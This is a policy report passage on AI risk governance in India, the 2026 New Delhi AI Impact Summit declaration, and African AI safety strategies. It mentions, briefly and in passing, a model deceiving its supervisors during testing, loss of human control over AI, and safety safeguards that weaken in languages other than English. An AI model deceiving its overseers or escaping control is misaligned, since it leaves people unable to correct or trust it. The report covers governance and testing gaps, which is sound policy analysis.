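In November 2025, the committee thought that India did not need a separate AI law "given the current assessment of risks". It matched examples of harm to existing statutes. The penal code and the Information Technology Act of 2000 cover impersonation with deepfakes, and laws on disability, caste, wages and transgender rights cover biased hiring tools. In general, India would regulate the uses of AI through each sector's regulator and would not regulate the underlying technology.

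Committee member Amlan Mohanty defended this approach to the German broadcaster DW. He contrasted the EU's strict obligations with India's preference for self-regulation and voluntary measures, which give developers more freedom. But the committee left room for regulators to make some voluntary measures mandatory as the industry matures.

Regulating by sector is hard to apply to frontier models because a model doesn't belong to a sector until someone uses it. The Reserve Bank can tell a bank how to use a chatbot, but it is not obvious which Indian regulator would tell the chatbot's developer to check whether the model can attack a power grid.

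Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, told parliament in December 2025 that the guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk systems (Lokmat Times, *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment*, 2025). The guidelines carry no penalties, so this is true only where another law restricts the deployment.

Some of those other laws are strict. Since 2022, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the national cybersecurity agency, has required organisations to report cyber incidents within six hours, a much shorter deadline than New York or California sets for frontier developers. But the duty applies only to cybersecurity incidents, so it would not apply if a family lost its food ration through a software error, or if a developer found during testing that a model deceives its supervisors.

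### What operates and what is only planned

The committee proposed several new bodies and relied on several old ones. The table shows how far each had got by October 2026.

| Body or resource | Status | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | Exists as a network of research projects; looking for a director in May 2026 | Not yet a working test centre for frontier models |
| Governance group | Operating since spring 2026 | Coordinates policy |
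| Technology and Policy Expert Committee | Operating since April 2026 | Advises the governance group |
| National AI incident database | Planned | Voluntary reporting |
| Sector regulators and CERT-In | Operating, with legal powers | Each covers only its own field |
| National compute pool | Operating, with more than 38,000 processors | Mostly for building and running models |

The Safety Institute is the body most relevant to catastrophic harm, because the committee wants it to test AI systems for risks, draft standards and represent India among the world's other safety institutes. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) announced the institute in January 2025, with a "hub and spoke" structure. The hub is part of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI funding programme, and the spokes are universities, research institutes and companies that take on projects.

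The projects are useful but barely address frontier risk. In an answer to the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament, the government listed their themes, including machine unlearning (making a model forget part of its training data), bias mitigation, privacy tools, explainable AI and tools for auditing algorithms. None of these themes is specifically about whether a model can help an attacker or evade control. In March 2026, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) still described the institute's work in general terms, as building safety, security and trust, and connecting the people involved.

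In May 2026, more than a year after the institute was announced, the ministry advertised for a director. The Hindustan Times opinion article from October argues that no Indian body, public or private, is dedicated solely to testing the models that companies release to Indian users. The article calls for a stronger institute, so it may emphasize the gap, but an institute without a director in its second year hardly seems ready.

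The institute's cost is difficult to determine because the clearest budget figures cover the whole mission. *India AI Mission* (2026), from the Bengaluru think tank Takshashila Institution, puts the original allocation at about ₹10,300 crore over five years (a crore is ten million). The ministry spent only ₹19 crore in the first year. It cut the second year's budget from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore, and has ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27. Even if it spends all of that, it will have used less than a fifth of the original allocation in three years. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When India's AI Ambitions Met Fiscal Reality*, more than 40 percent of the spending goes to computing, while funding for governance is limited.

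Private companies supply India's national computing pool with more than 38,000 graphics processors, at around ₹115 per hour each. Aryan's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* reports that in October 2026 the government asked for bids to supply another 10,000, of which it plans to keep 3,000 for its own use. According to Takshashila, more than 85 percent of the computing subsidy has gone to developing Indian generative models. Testing a model usually takes far less computing than training one, so a chip shortage is probably not what holds the institute back.

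The committee proposed an AI Governance Group chaired by the government's principal scientific adviser. The ministry created it under a different name, the AI Governance and Economic Group, and its members include the scientific adviser, the chief economic adviser and the heads of several departments. Business Standard's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies, tech oversight* reports that the group plans to set legal boundaries for AI products. It also wants to fund selected uses in health care, agriculture and education that can show results in 12 to 18 months. That is a sensible agenda for a development ministry, but a group seeking results so soon may not spend much time on catastrophes that have no precedent.

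The expert committee advises this group on what AI can do and where the law has gaps. Business Standard's *Govt sets up committee for expert advisory on India's AI governance* (2026) reports that the ministry's top civil servant chairs the committee. Members include Ravindran, representatives of three industry bodies, and the director of IIT Gandhinagar. The original proposal also called for members with experience in national security and law enforcement.

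The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary the government issued for the summit it hosted that February, still listed the incident database as a medium-term task. Telecom engineers have drafted a standard format for incident reports in their own sector. The committee wants organisations to report their own failures without fear of penalties. That should bring in more reports, but a company or state agency with something to hide can still choose not to report.

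The older regulators have the most practical power. The Reserve Bank already requires banks to monitor cyber risks and report incidents, and the securities regulator applies its own cybersecurity rules to automated trading. These regulators know their sectors and can punish firms, but they have no obvious reason to employ specialists in dangerous model capabilities.

### Claude Mythos and the war room

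In 2026 Indian agencies had to deal with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model that was very good at finding weaknesses in software. *Cert-In operationalises AI war room to work on frontier AI models* (Aryan, 2026) reports that four agencies got access through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted programme: CERT-In, the national cybercrime centre, the centre that protects critical infrastructure, and a telecom department platform. The United States then restricted foreigners' access to Mythos, and the Indian agencies lost theirs. In July the Indian government was negotiating with Washington and the companies to get it back.

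Meanwhile, CERT-In had set up what the press called a war room. Its staff use weaker models to look for flaws in the systems of leading public sector companies, so that the companies can fix them before stronger models are widely available. S. Krishnan, the ministry's secretary, called the exercise a dry run. He estimates in Mint's *India tests open-source AI models to gauge cyber flaws as threats escalate* that the weaker models have about 60 percent of Mythos's overall performance, while Aryan reports 60 to 70 percent. Neither article explains how CERT-In measured this. If the weaker models mainly find the easier flaws, the ones left may be those a skilled attacker with Mythos would use.

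The war room tests Indian software with the help of AI. It is a different job to test a new model and find out how dangerous it is. For that, an Indian body would need:

- a copy of the model, or access to it, before the developer releases it;
- specialists who know how to draw out dangerous abilities that a model does not show at first;
- a secure place to run the tests;
- a legal power or an agreement that makes the developer wait if the results are bad.

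CERT-In has some of the specialists and a secure testing environment. It can examine an open model after release, since anyone can download one. But no Indian law compels a foreign developer to share a closed model before release, and India's access to Mythos depended on Anthropic's consent and American policy. In late 2026, therefore, probably no Indian body could properly test such a model before release, let alone block its release.

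The loss of Mythos also fits the committee's unusual category of systemic risk, because another country's regulation interrupted India's supply of AI when Indian defenders wanted it. *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026), a Business Standard opinion column, similarly treats frontier AI as both a geopolitical and an operational risk. Loss of access is not a catastrophic harm under any of the Western definitions.

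An American official could reply that restricting a powerful hacking tool is a way of preventing catastrophe, and that lacking a tool is not a harm caused by AI. That is a good reason to leave lack of access out of a definition of catastrophic harm, but the restriction would still make India easier to attack if criminals got a similar model before Indian defenders did. The result would be an ordinary cyberattack on critical infrastructure, which is on everyone's list of catastrophic harms.

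### Cancelled food cards in Telangana

One of the best-documented cases of severe harm from an automated system in India involves Samagra Vedika, which is not a frontier model. The southern state of Telangana uses this software to find households that receive subsidised food without being entitled to it. The software combines records from many government databases and estimates which belong to the same person. This is difficult because many people share a name and clerks spell the same name differently. If the software links a poor man to a car owner with a similar name, his family appears too rich for food aid.

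That happened to Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad. The system confused her husband, a rickshaw puller called Syed Ali, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. Tapasya, Kumar Sambhav and Divij Joshi reported her case in an Al Jazeera investigation published in January 2024. They found that Telangana had cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards between 2014 and 2019, and rejected about 142,000 new applications without notice. Some of the cancellations were made before the software was introduced, and many were probably correct.

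In April 2022, India's Supreme Court ordered Telangana to recheck the cancelled cards by visiting the households. By that July, officials had processed 205,734 review requests and found 15,471 households (7.5 percent) eligible. If the same share of all 1.86 million cancellations were wrong, about 140,000 households would have lost food aid they were entitled to. This is a rough estimate, because the people who asked for a review may not be typical of those who lost their cards.

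The state said it was removing ineligible households from the rolls, and its own review upheld more than nine in ten of the cancellations it examined. Accurate rolls matter because money spent on ineligible families, such as those who own cars, can't be used to feed poorer ones. But the state was checking its own work, and even a low error rate is serious when the families wrongly removed need the rice. People with very little time, money or paperwork also had to prove that they were eligible.

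Nobody has worked out how many people fell ill or died because of the errors. Whatever the number, the Californian and EU definitions would both exclude the case because the software is not a general-purpose model. The EU's AI Act instead addresses this kind of harm under a separate category, "high-risk" systems, which includes those that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits.

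India's guidelines have no comparable category with binding duties. The committee warns against exclusion in general, but its table of harms and applicable laws omits wrongly denied welfare. One of the forewords praises Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, as a model for the world. An incident database would help if people like Bismillah Bee could report to it directly, as the committee intends. If it relied mainly on organisations, Telangana's food department would have to report its own mistakes. The criticism that Western rules ignore welfare exclusion is therefore only partly right, and it applies at least as much to India's own rules.

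### The argument within India

Many Indian researchers think that such everyday harms should come first. *AI Ethics for the Global South* (Vijayakumar, 2024), a discussion paper for the Delhi think tank RIS, is mainly about extraction of data and resources, exclusion, the dominance of one culture's values, and weak enforcement. Anupama Vijayakumar expects call centres to close as companies automate them, and fears that workers without new skills will have no place in an AI economy. She wants developing countries to back an Indian-led model of governance centred on development. An Indian think tank has an interest in Indian leadership, however, and the other countries may not agree.

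CeRAI, the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, similarly names bias, exclusion, data breaches, misinformation and copyright violations as risks of systems already in use. The government seems to consider deepfakes the most pressing of these harms. It tightened its rules on them in February 2026, and IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw has since called them a "nuisance which can cause huge problems in society", as The New Indian Express's *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) reports.

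The strongest argument for this order of priorities is that India has more influence over how AI is used at home than over how frontier models are built. A few companies abroad build those models, and the Indian Ministry of Finance's *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India* observes that only a small set of firms can afford to. An Indian regulator can stop an Indian state from cancelling food cards much more easily than it can change how OpenAI trains a model. Britain's institute will test frontier models whether or not India does, and Indians will also benefit if developers fix dangerous flaws as a result.

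Arguments for paying more attention to frontier risk became much more prominent after the incidents of summer 2026. In *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (Ravindran and Joshi, 2026), the chair of the guidelines committee called for independent checks of AI systems and tiered rules on access, less than a year after his committee had recommended mostly voluntary measures. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) reported a renewed debate about binding oversight and independent testing.

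Some business leaders want stricter rules too. A Malayalam-language report by the news outlet ETV Bharat (2026) quotes Srikanth Velamakanni, chair of the industry body Nasscom. He wants India to make its own safety accords rather than copy the voluntary one American companies signed with President Trump in September. He also wants India to tighten safety rules as systems become more autonomous, to avoid major disasters. Soumen Mandal, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, wants outside agencies to test systems before release. Others in the report are more concerned with Indian languages, users who know little about AI, or making foreign companies follow the same rules as Indian ones.

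The two sides' disagreement about priorities matters because they are competing for a small number of officials and specialists, but they need some of the same things. The Hindustan Times article calls for an institute that could check whether models are safe in Indian languages and contexts, and whether the armed forces can trust what they buy. A foreign institute is unlikely to do either for India. Testers who learn to find dangerous failures in Hindi or Tamil would help with both everyday harms and frontier risks, even if India never gets access to closed models before release.

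By October 2026 the government had moved towards legislation. On 8 October, Vaishnaw promised to release a consultation paper on safety, humanity, skilling, inclusivity and harms within a month (Hindustan Times, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month*). At the same event, Krishnan said people now lay out existential risks "far more explicitly" than before. Vaishnaw still expected industry to do most of the regulating.

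Two weeks later he went further, arguing in Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* that the risks of AI had crossed a "threshold" and that India should now have a law. He wanted people to keep control of AI agents and models and be able to stop them if necessary. He did not say what the threshold was, who would stop a model, or how India would stop one running on servers abroad.

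## The New Delhi summit of February 2026

In February 2026, eight months before he called for an AI law, Vaishnaw was one of the hosts of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. It was the fourth summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park, and the first in the Global South. Ninety governments have since endorsed the summit's declaration, which does not contain the words "risk" or "safety".

### From "safety" to "impact"

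The British government called its 2023 meeting the AI Safety Summit, and TIME describes the series as originally a place for governments to coordinate against threats from advanced AI. South Korea and Britain left "safety" out of the title of the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 and added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. Safety was still central, and ten countries and the EU agreed to cooperate as a network of safety institutes, though Research ICT Africa (2026), a South African think tank, points out that these countries were largely from the Global North. France called its meeting of February 2025 the AI Action Summit and turned it towards economic opportunity, sustainability and the public interest. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, for nearly opposite reasons. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) quotes Vice President J.D. Vance on "hand-wringing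 about safety", while the British government thought the text did too little about national security. India then chose the word "impact", meaning getting useful AI to farmers, patients and pupils who don't yet have it.

In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) counted the references to "AI safety" in each summit's declaration. They found 15 at Bletchley, 14 at Seoul, 6 at Paris and none at New Delhi. Counting phrases is a crude method, but by this measure most of the decline came before the New Delhi summit.

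### What the declaration contains

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the full text. It has seven thematic sections, which the hosts called "chakras". In each, the signatories describe an aim and acknowledge one or two projects.

| Section | Aim | Project |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Affordable access to AI and connectivity | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
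| Economic growth and social good | Wide adoption of AI | Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of successful uses |
| Secure and trusted AI | Public trust in AI | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of testing tools and benchmarks |
| Science | Shared research infrastructure | Network of AI for Science institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | Access to knowledge and services | Platform for exchanging good practice |
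| Human capital | Skills and training | Principles for reskilling and a workforce playbook |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | AI that uses less energy | Guiding principles and an infrastructure playbook |

None of this is binding, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times in a text of fewer than a thousand words. The signatories only "take note of" most of the projects, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging them without approving them. They promise no money, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres has separately proposed a fund to build AI capacity in developing countries.

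The passage on security and trust consists of two short paragraphs. The signatories call "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" foundational to trust and the benefits of AI, and note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They then recognise the importance of security in AI systems, voluntary measures by industry, technical solutions, and policies that enable innovation while promoting the public interest.

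The text does not specify whether "security" means protecting AI systems from hackers or protecting people from AI. A government could plausibly interpret the word as including cyberattacks or biological weapons, but it would be much harder to interpret it as including loss of control. The text does not mention severe or catastrophic harm.

More surprisingly, the text also omits everyday harms, with no mention of bias, discrimination, privacy, disinformation or human rights. The only drawback of AI that the signatories openly acknowledge is its growing demand for energy, infrastructure and natural resources. They address job losses indirectly, through retraining. The Bletchley signatories had at least listed some of these harms. The New Delhi text does not address incitement either, although Myanmar and Ethiopia both endorsed it.

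Some press summaries credited the declaration with more than it contains. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) lists ethical safeguards and transparency among the declaration's ambitions, but neither term appears in the declaration's text.

### The draft of 10 February

Safety had disappeared from the declaration before the delegates arrived. On 10 February, nine days before the date on the declaration, officials in Brussels sent EU member states a draft labelled "revised", the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). Its passage on security and trust is identical to the one in the final version. Elsewhere, the drafters later corrected some spelling and grammar and replaced placeholders with the list of endorsers. If governments had argued about safety, they had finished by then. According to the Oman Observer, the Indian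 government said it released the declaration a day late to collect more signatures, which makes sense if the wording was already fixed.

The preparatory work for the summit used the word "safety". Singh and Bharadwaj's collection describes a working group on "Safe and Trusted AI" that proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared store of resources for testing AI in the Global South. The corresponding section of the declaration is called "Secure and Trusted AI", and the store seems to have become the Trusted AI Commons.

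The United States may be part of the reason. Its government had removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute in June 2025, and the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI". The United States had refused to sign in Paris, so India had good reason to want its signature, and softer wording may have helped to get it. This is a guess, but it is a more likely explanation than Indian indifference, because the guidelines that India published three months earlier list loss of control among their six categories of risk.

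### Counting the signatories

The reported number of endorsers ranges from 86 to 92, mostly because countries kept joining and some reporters left out the two international organisations. These are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency that finances rural projects.

| Official count | Total | Countries | Organisations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2026 | 88 | 86 | 2 | First announcement |
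| Indian embassy's copy, undated | 89 | 87 | 2 | Bangladesh joined |
| 24 February 2026 | 91 | 89 | 2 | Costa Rica and Guatemala joined |
| Foreign ministry's current list | 92 | 90 | 2 | Colombia joined |

The first row is Vaishnaw's own breakdown, which Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported. The second comes from the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), and the third from a government statement in IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives "89 countries and the EU", which omits IFAD. One of the Carnegie India essays gives 92 countries plus the two organisations, which counts the organisations twice.

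This is the longest list of endorsers in the series, and it includes China, Russia and every member of the G7. But it has large gaps in the Global South. Only twelve of Africa's 54 countries are on it. South Africa and Nigeria are both absent, although Nigeria had signed at Bletchley. Their absence may mean disagreement or just slow paperwork.

### What the companies promised

Vaishnaw also announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which thirteen developers signed. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and the Indian firm Sarvam AI. TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* also names Google, Microsoft and three more Indian developers: BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. The companies made two voluntary promises:

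- to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity;
- to strengthen the testing of their systems in under-represented languages and cultural contexts, especially in the Global South.

At Seoul, sixteen companies had agreed to define levels of severe risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it below those levels. Neither New Delhi promise includes a point at which a company would stop. The Seoul promises still stand, but the governments in New Delhi did not use the summit to check whether companies were keeping them.

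The language promise bears most directly on safety. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call it the first of its kind. They explain why translating an English test is not enough. Tuberculosis is common in India but rare in much of the West, so a health test written in English and translated into Hindi may omit questions that Indian patients have about the disease. Many languages with millions of speakers also appear in only one benchmark.

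Language testing also matters for the Western list of catastrophes. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, made this argument in July in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). Tests of whether models help with weapons and cyberattacks are mostly in English, but attackers also speak other languages, and some evidence suggests that safeguards weaken outside English. Local conditions also change how dangerous an answer is, because information that is of little use to an attacker where the law tightly controls biological materials may be a real help where it doesn't.

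Even so, a company could keep its New Delhi promise by checking that a chatbot gives farmers good advice in Telugu, without checking whether it would help an attacker in the same language. The second test needs people who know both the language and the weapons science, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that such people are scarce.

Nobody has the power to enforce the promise, either. Bhatia and colleagues want outside researchers to run their own evaluations and companies to publish the results of internal ones. Some companies already give researchers access, but the companies choose which researchers get it.

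### The Global South AI Safety Research Network

On 20 February, five organisations launched a research network at the summit. It appeared in the session's title as the Global South AI Safety Research Network, but the founders called it the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, another instance of "trust" replacing "safety". Digital Watch's record of the session, *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), lists the founders as Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group; CeRAI at IIT Madras; the Global Center for AI Governance; ITS Rio in Brazil; and the International Innovation Corps.

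Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, argued that many developing countries are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon. She thinks local organisations can partly fill the gap because they see failures that laboratory tests miss. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave the example of speakers of some local languages, who describe a pregnant woman's waters breaking with a phrase that means "thrown away water". A health chatbot that takes the phrase literally could miss an emergency.

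The network planned five projects for its first year:

- benchmarks for AI in several languages;
- a classification of gender-related harms, for use in an incident database;
- guidance for governments that buy AI systems;
- better evaluation methods, with a study of effects on jobs;
- an assessment of AI tools for health workers.

None of the five is about weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. That is reasonable for a small network whose strength is local knowledge, but its members will not replace a safety institute that can test frontier models for those dangers. They also have no power over companies. Amir Banifatemi, who leads responsible AI at the technology firm Cognizant, said at the launch that "there is no penalty of not being safe". Balaraman Ravindran, whose centre helped found the network, worried about duplication because other groups were starting similar networks at the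 same time.

In May the network announced a Global South AI Safety Report, with "safety" back in the title. Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026) describes plans for the report to categorise harms that depend on local context and identify where existing safety frameworks fall short. The report's co-chairs, Kalika Bali and Vukosi Marivate, hope to publish the first edition before the next summit, in Switzerland in 2027. In a submission to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the network also asked for evaluators independent of industry and for more attention to environmental harm and the concentration of power.

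### Correction or dilution?

Supporters of the change from "safety" to "impact" think that talk of existential risk had drawn attention away from harms that were already happening. The AI Now Institute (2026), an American research group critical of the technology industry, wrote before the summit that Bletchley had emphasized future dangers such as bioweapons and killer robots. In its view, this provoked a heated debate about the need to return to existing material harms, and New Delhi might be a chance to challenge the dominant framing.

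Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India believes the summit succeeded in this. She argues that it made development and the spread of AI legitimate aims of international cooperation, which governments need not postpone until they have dealt with safety. Carnegie India advised one of the summit's working groups, so she is not a detached observer.

At the launch of the research network, Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, complained that developing countries had been largely shut out of the safety debate. Unlike Singh, he wanted to keep the word "safety" but widen its meaning to include environmental harm, bias and misinformation.

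Decent evidence supports this reading. Ninety countries endorsed the declaration, against 28 at Bletchley, and the language promise addresses a defect that earlier summits had neglected. Participation from outside government was also wider. The organisers behind the Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva* (2026) helped bring nearly 50 academics and civil society leaders from the Global Majority to the city.

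But the declaration itself is poor evidence that the purpose was to bring present harms back to the centre, because it does not name any. It offered no more to a woman in Telangana who lost her food card because of a software error than to someone worried about an engineered epidemic.

Critics say the summit weakened the focus on safety just as AI was becoming more dangerous. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, told Nolan that people in the corridors discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever". None of these concerns reached the official outcome. Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026) similarly reported criticism that the declaration was too generic to protect the public. Asianet Newsable covered a side event for about 250 people that week, where the complaint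 was that "safety is clearly not the priority" in the race to build more powerful systems.

The timing supports the critics. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, presented it in New Delhi, but the declaration does not refer to it. The dispute over Claude Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face followed within months. The delegates could not have foreseen those particular events, but they already had a scientific summary of the dangers.

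Speaking at the network's launch, Abhishek Singh of the IndiaAI Mission accepted that the scientists had identified the risks of frontier models, but said governments also need tools and benchmarks to measure them, including in India's 22 official languages. Brookings similarly argues that safety remained on the summit's agenda as practical work on testing and standards. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about loss of control, thought it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all and hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

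These replies show that safety work took place in New Delhi, but they do not explain why governments left it out of the declaration they signed. A declaration can give officials a reason to spend money at home. Singh and Bharadwaj's collection credits Bletchley with prompting several governments to set up safety institutes. An official in Nairobi or Jakarta who wants a budget for testing dangerous capabilities can still cite the Bletchley declaration, but would find very little to cite in the New Delhi one.

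The critics are therefore right about the declaration, but it would be unfair to blame the Global South for it. References to safety had already fallen sharply in Paris, and the American government was the most hostile to international rules. During the summit, India and the United States also signed a bilateral statement supporting an approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion of investment in India over two years, and some policymakers told Nolan that the event often felt like a trade fair. Commercial interests probably did at least as much as development priorities to push safety out of the text.

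The next summit is in Geneva in 2027. Tejas Bharadwaj of Carnegie India suggests that the Swiss hosts explore an institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. The new institution could audit AI models independently and give developing countries access to testing tools. He also thinks that the leading AI powers have little interest in a global watchdog.

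## African governments and researchers on AI risk

In July 2024, a year and a half before the New Delhi summit, the African Union (AU), an organisation of 55 states, adopted its *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024). Member states' foreign ministers approved it in Accra, where they met as the AU's Executive Council. The strategy contains a much longer list of AI harms than any in the summit's declaration.

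The strategy is mainly a development plan. Its drafters quote an estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI could add up to $1.5 trillion to Africa's economy, and most of the fifteen areas for action concern adoption, skills, data or investment. They sort the main risks into four groups:

- environmental risks, meaning carbon emissions, data centres' demand for fresh water, and electronic waste;
- system-level risks, meaning biased systems and breaches of privacy;
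- structural risks, such as job losses, wider gaps between men and women, and the AI divide between countries that can build and use advanced AI and those that can't;
- risks to African values, such as hate speech, election manipulation, unlawful surveillance, foreign influence and the misuse of indigenous knowledge.

None of the four groups includes biological weapons or loss of control. The chapter on safety and security is closer to the Western lists. It borrows from a British government paper and warns of cyberattacks, damage to political systems, and physical danger once generative AI is part of critical infrastructure or military equipment. It also describes how AI could escalate a conflict by mistake if one state's system wrongly predicts an attack, the state arms itself, and its neighbours arm in response.

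One recommendation is that the AU Commission, the union's executive, should lead Africa's part in global debates about "existential risks". The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights had already gone further on human control. In 2021 it called on states to keep AI under human control and wanted this codified as a human rights principle. A system that nobody can overrule would violate that principle even if it caused no deaths.

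One proposal in the strategy, a regional ethics board, could in theory cover frontier AI. The board would review applications from research groups that plan large new AI systems with significant effects on African societies. But the companies that build such systems are mostly in the United States and China and have no obvious reason to apply.

### What the African Union has done since

The African Union (AU) plans to spend 2025 and 2026 on governance frameworks, advisory boards and fundraising, then hold a review in 2027 and start the core projects in 2028. It also promised an annual conference and a centre of excellence on AI safety and security, as well as a group of experts on AI and peace.

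The expert group is the clearest result so far. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AU had appointed its members by August 2025. The paper still called for an annual forum and found no dedicated AI safety centre on the continent. It also says the strategy gave too little attention to technical measures, such as tools for detecting disinformation. The OECD's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), an entry in its database of AI policies, summarises the plan's aims and its timetable up to 2030, but this is not evidence that anyone has carried the plan out.

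Slow progress would have a precedent. The AU adopted a convention on cybersecurity and personal data in 2014, but it came into force only in June 2023, a much longer wait than the time it takes a frontier model to become outdated.

### An African agenda for AI safety

The most detailed African account of AI risk is a paper by the researchers Segun and Adams, which 23 other people also signed. It gives African examples for each of the three categories in the *International AI Safety Report* (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks). Segun and Adams work at the Global Center on AI Governance, which later helped found the research network launched in New Delhi.

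When Segun and colleagues discuss malicious uses of AI, they often suspect governments. Ugandan police claim that facial recognition cameras have helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, and activists fear that the police will use the same cameras against the opposition. Segun and colleagues also count reliance on foreign companies as a safety risk. Huawei plans to invest $430 million in African data centres, and Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 have announced a $1 billion programme in Kenya. As a warning, the researchers cite a 2020 report that China had spied on the AU's headquarters through cameras supplied by Huawei. The Chinese government denies the spying.

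The scientists' report treats "loss of control" as a malfunction, but Segun and colleagues classify it as malicious use, alongside militarisation. Their example is an armed group that captures an army's AI-enabled weapons. Such groups have already attacked bases in Nigeria and Mali. Under the usual definition, this would not be loss of control, because the armed group would control the weapons.

Their account omits biological and chemical weapons, which the scientists' report covers. This is surprising, given that Africa has had several Ebola epidemics.

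They add local causes of malfunction to the familiar worries about errors and bias. A power cut can stop a diagnostic tool during an examination, and a model trained mostly on American and European data may give wrong answers about African patients.

African accounts of systemic AI risk include the loss of outsourced office work as a route out of poverty. English-speaking African countries have spent a decade attracting call centres and similar work, and an industry association counts almost two million digital workers in Kenya. If companies in rich countries automate this work, they no longer need to send it abroad. The accounts also include electronic waste. Data centres constantly replace their chips, and old electronics often end up in places like Agbogbloshie, a dump in Accra that takes in an estimated 15,000 tons. Only 11 African countries have a national law or policy on such waste.

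The evidence behind these cases is uneven. Kenya recorded about 840 million cyber threats in the last three months of 2024, but that figure doesn't show how many attacks succeeded or how many involved AI. OpenAI banned the accounts of a group that had used ChatGPT to write comments about Ghana's presidential election, which proves that the group tried to influence the election but not that it affected votes. The figures on facial recognition are much firmer. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial systems and found error rates of 0.8 percent for light-skinned men and 34.7 percent for dark-skinned women.

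### The five-point plan

Segun and colleagues recommend that African governments and institutions:

- base AI policy on human rights, especially those of the people most exposed to economic harm;
- set up an African AI safety institute;
- teach the public about AI through schools, campaigns and online courses;
- build early warning systems for deepfakes and incitement, with benchmarks in at least 25 African languages;
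- hold a yearly AU forum on AI safety and security, with a mandate of at least ten years.

The institute would test models developed in Africa and study the risks of AI in the region. It would also evaluate frontier models if it had enough computing power. The forum would publish an annual report on incidents and negotiate with technology companies on behalf of all its members. Joint negotiation may be the most useful idea in the plan, since a single African government is a small customer compared with all 55 together.

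The early warning system would scan social media, messaging and radio for inflammatory stories in languages such as Kiswahili and Oromo. It might have helped in Ethiopia, where Facebook's moderators missed many such stories. But a system that finds incitement in private messages can also find criticism of the president. The paper raises concerns about surveillance in Uganda and Zimbabwe, but it does not explain who would run the system or how to keep the security services away from it. It also does not estimate the cost of any of the five points.

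### Why the same disaster could be worse

Cecil Abungu, one of the 25 authors, argues more generally for taking advanced AI seriously. He coordinates the ILINA Program, an AI safety research group with close ties to Strathmore University in Kenya. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) define such AI as systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people. They expected it within five to ten years.

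They think AI will do more damage in countries that are already vulnerable because of weak state institutions, recurring wars, economies built on cheap labour, high trust in technology, or cultures with little influence abroad. From these vulnerabilities they derive six dangers: a harsher economy, deadlier wars, lasting dictatorship, mass manipulation, cultural subordination, and AI that departs from what humans intend and might cause human extinction.

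Abungu and his co-authors work out the economic danger in most detail. Poor countries compete mainly on low wages, so automation reduces demand for their workers. Online services are affected first, because a company can replace a telemarketer abroad with software at home. Robots may then replace factory workers too. As export income falls, poor countries have even less bargaining power with the countries that own the technology. Each step is plausible, and economists such as Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have made similar arguments, but the later steps are forecasts about machines that did not exist when the argument was written.

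The argument about vulnerability applies least well to their sixth danger, extinction. An AI system capable of killing everyone could do so even where institutions are strong, so poor countries have the same reason to fear extinction as rich ones. Vulnerability matters more in disasters that people can contain.

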